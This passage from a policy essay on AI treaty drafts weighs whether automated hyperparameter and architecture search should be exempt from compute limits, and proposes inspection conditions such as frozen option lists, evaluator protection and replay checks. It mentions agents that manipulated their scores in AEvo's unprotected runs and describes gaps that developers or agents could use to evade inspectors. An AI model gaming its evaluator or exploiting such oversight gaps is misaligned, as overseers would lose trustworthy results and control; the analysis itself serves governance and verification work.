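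Such savings matter because the draft limits training by the amount of computation used. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval unless the coalition lowered the thresholds. The calculation is the same whether the savings come from people, TPE or an agent.

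The weakness of an effect-based rule is that nobody knows how much a search will find until it has run. Scher and colleagues face the same problem with training. They would prefer to limit capabilities, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. For research, the draft partly addresses the problem by requiring governments to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A team whose permitted tuning run unexpectedly halved training costs could then report the result instead of publishing it.

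An earlier version of the treaty, *Article VIII*, restricted any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise the models' capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use. The improvement didn't have to be significant, so the restriction would have covered even a 0.1% gain from grid search on a frontier model.

The 2025 draft comes close to a fixed-space rule in two places. The coalition keeps a whitelist of AI techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only those techniques. The whitelist is in effect a search space that people fix for all developers. A developer could tune listed techniques, but a new optimizer written by an agent could not be used in these runs until officials added it to the list. The coalition also pre-approves a set of small modifications that the developer may make during a run, and the developer reports each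 one it uses. A program could search within that set.

Neither provision is an exemption, however. People fix the options and examine them before training starts. The developer must also hand over the training code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.

### Rules about capability or pace

Other proposals define the danger by what an AI system can do. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems capable of disempowering humanity. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a British bill introduced in September 2026 defines superintelligent systems by their ability to neutralize or circumvent human authorities. These definitions don't need an exemption for TPE, because a method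 for choosing learning rates has none of these abilities.

The exemption could still matter before any system reaches such a threshold. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the British bill, which ControlAI drafted, would also monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligent AI. Someone would have to decide whether automated AI research is a precursor and whether it includes tuning. The American bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established rules, and the pause would presumably stop people as well as programs from tuning the models concerned.

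A third approach is to limit the pace of progress. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban "runaway intelligence explosions" and verify each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says development should take many years, perhaps a decade. Company safety frameworks also use the speed of AI research as a warning sign.

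A pace limit largely spares ordinary tuning without needing an explicit exemption. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, ten of which people spend choosing settings. A perfect, instant tuner would cut the project to 90 days, making it 1.1 times as fast. An agent that did the other 90 days' work five times as fast would cut the project to 28 days, including the ten for settings, making it 3.6 times as fast. A limit set at a twofold speedup would therefore apply to the agent but not the tuner. Tuning is also part of the baseline, because researchers were already doing it in the years used for comparison.

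But a developer might double its speed by buying more chips or hiring more people, and regulators would need internal records to tell whether that was the cause. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in the summer of 2026 would help regulators get this information. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, federal evaluators could ask developers for figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. The bill would not ban this work.

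Counting the steps taken without human review could be misleading. A TPE search may run 200 trials that nobody reviews, while an engineer may glance at each of an agent's edits before approving it. By that count, the TPE search would look more autonomous than the agent.

### Conditions that an inspector could check

A government that wanted to exempt some searches could require specific safeguards. Each of the five conditions below admits some of the systems and excludes others. The compute cap is an example, equal to one week on 16 chips.

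| Condition | A search that passes | A search that fails | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of options is frozen and deposited before the run | TPE on the 14 settings | Autoresearch, where the agent writes new options | Every candidate matches the deposited list |
| People approve every addition | Neural Search-space Evolution, if people add the new operations | *Large Discovery Models*, where a language model adds settings when progress stalls | Each approval predates the first trial |
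| The searcher can't change the evaluator | Autoresearch, if the agent has no write access to the scoring file | AEvo without its protective framework | An independent run reproduces the score |
| The whole search uses at most 2,688 chip-hours | A night of autoresearch, at about eight hours on one chip | Neural Search-space Evolution, at 4,000 GPU-hours | Chip monitoring and declared workloads |
| The searcher is a fixed, hand-written program | TPE | Qwen3.5-27B choosing values for the same settings | A replay gives the same proposals |

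The frozen list is the easiest condition to check. Before the run, the developer gives the inspector a *hash* of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. After the run, software can check every candidate in the log against the list. AgentNAS's slots allow about 10^18 networks, but a run of 160 trials needs only 160 checks.

The deposit has to contain the code behind each option. Otherwise, a developer could list "custom optimizer" and have a language model write the code later. Developers may not want to publish their code, but inspectors could review it under supervision at the training site without taking copies away, following a model from Scher and colleagues. A frozen list also doesn't show who thought of the options. A developer could run an agent in secret, copy its best ideas into the list and present them as human work. Comparing the list with the log can't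 reveal this, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblowers, all of which the MIRI draft provides for.

Human approval is limited by the time reviewers have. With autoresearch, a reviewer would have five minutes for each edit, all night. Reviewing the 61 options that an agent wrote for one tabular model is more manageable. It would take about 20 hours at 20 minutes each, and the team could then reuse the options on many datasets. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Since a timestamp proves only that someone clicked a button, inspectors could learn more by asking reviewers to explain a sample of the changes they approved, or by inserting a few flawed changes and checking whether anyone rejects them.

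An inspector can check the evaluator by comparing its files before and after the run, then testing the best candidates on a separate machine with new data. This would expose manipulated scores like those in two of AEvo's three unprotected runs. But a sound evaluator doesn't make a search harmless, because it can also guide an agent towards a much more capable model. Protecting the evaluator makes the reported results trustworthy, which helps with every other check, but it doesn't justify an exemption by itself.

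The compute cap gives the strangest results. It excludes Neural Search-space Evolution, which uses 27 human-supplied operations, but admits an agent that can rewrite a whole training script. Counting arithmetic operations would be fairer, since some chips are much faster than others, but it wouldn't fix this problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s (a common AI chip) take about a week to perform 10^22 arithmetic operations. A hundred five-minute runs on one H100 would use about 0.3% of that.

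A cap must also apply to the search as a whole, because a developer could otherwise divide it into many small runs. The MIRI draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100s operate outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster could run about 1.7 million five-minute experiments a year. Each experiment would be far below the threshold for approval, and a discovery from any of them could be used in a much larger model. The draft's research restrictions would still apply, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small efforts on ordinary hardware are hard to detect.

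Inspectors can test the searcher by replaying its decisions. Given the program's code, its random seed (the number that determines its random choices) and the log of earlier scores, TPE should propose the same next candidate as in the original run. This check takes little compute because nobody has to train the candidates again. It would also reveal whether an undisclosed model had proposed candidates. In Centaur, for example, most of the language model's trials would not match the proposals from CMA-ES. A developer could forge the whole log, but the inspector could then retrain a random sample of candidates and compare the scores. Article VII of the MIRI draft already allows officials to rerun declared workloads.

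It's harder to set limits on a searcher that is a language model. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They considered this difficulty manageable because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through such research. A year later, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides described the largest AI companies as increasingly using their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research. An inspector could record which model a developer uses and which tools the model can access, but couldn't predict from that what the model will propose.

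The most defensible exemption would require a hand-written searcher, a deposited list of options and a capped total budget, and it would exclude methods for training frontier models. TPE applied to a medical classifier would qualify easily. The second stage of AgentNAS could qualify once people had reviewed the modules, but the stage in which the language model writes them would not. Both TPE and AgentNAS would lose the exemption if the resulting model wrote the next list of options.

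Even the exclusion for frontier models is difficult to enforce, because a method developed for one use can be applied to another. The search that produced Lion used small models, but MosaicML later trained a much larger language model with Lion. An inspector who had approved the search as small and harmless would have had to reconsider when someone applied its result at that scale.
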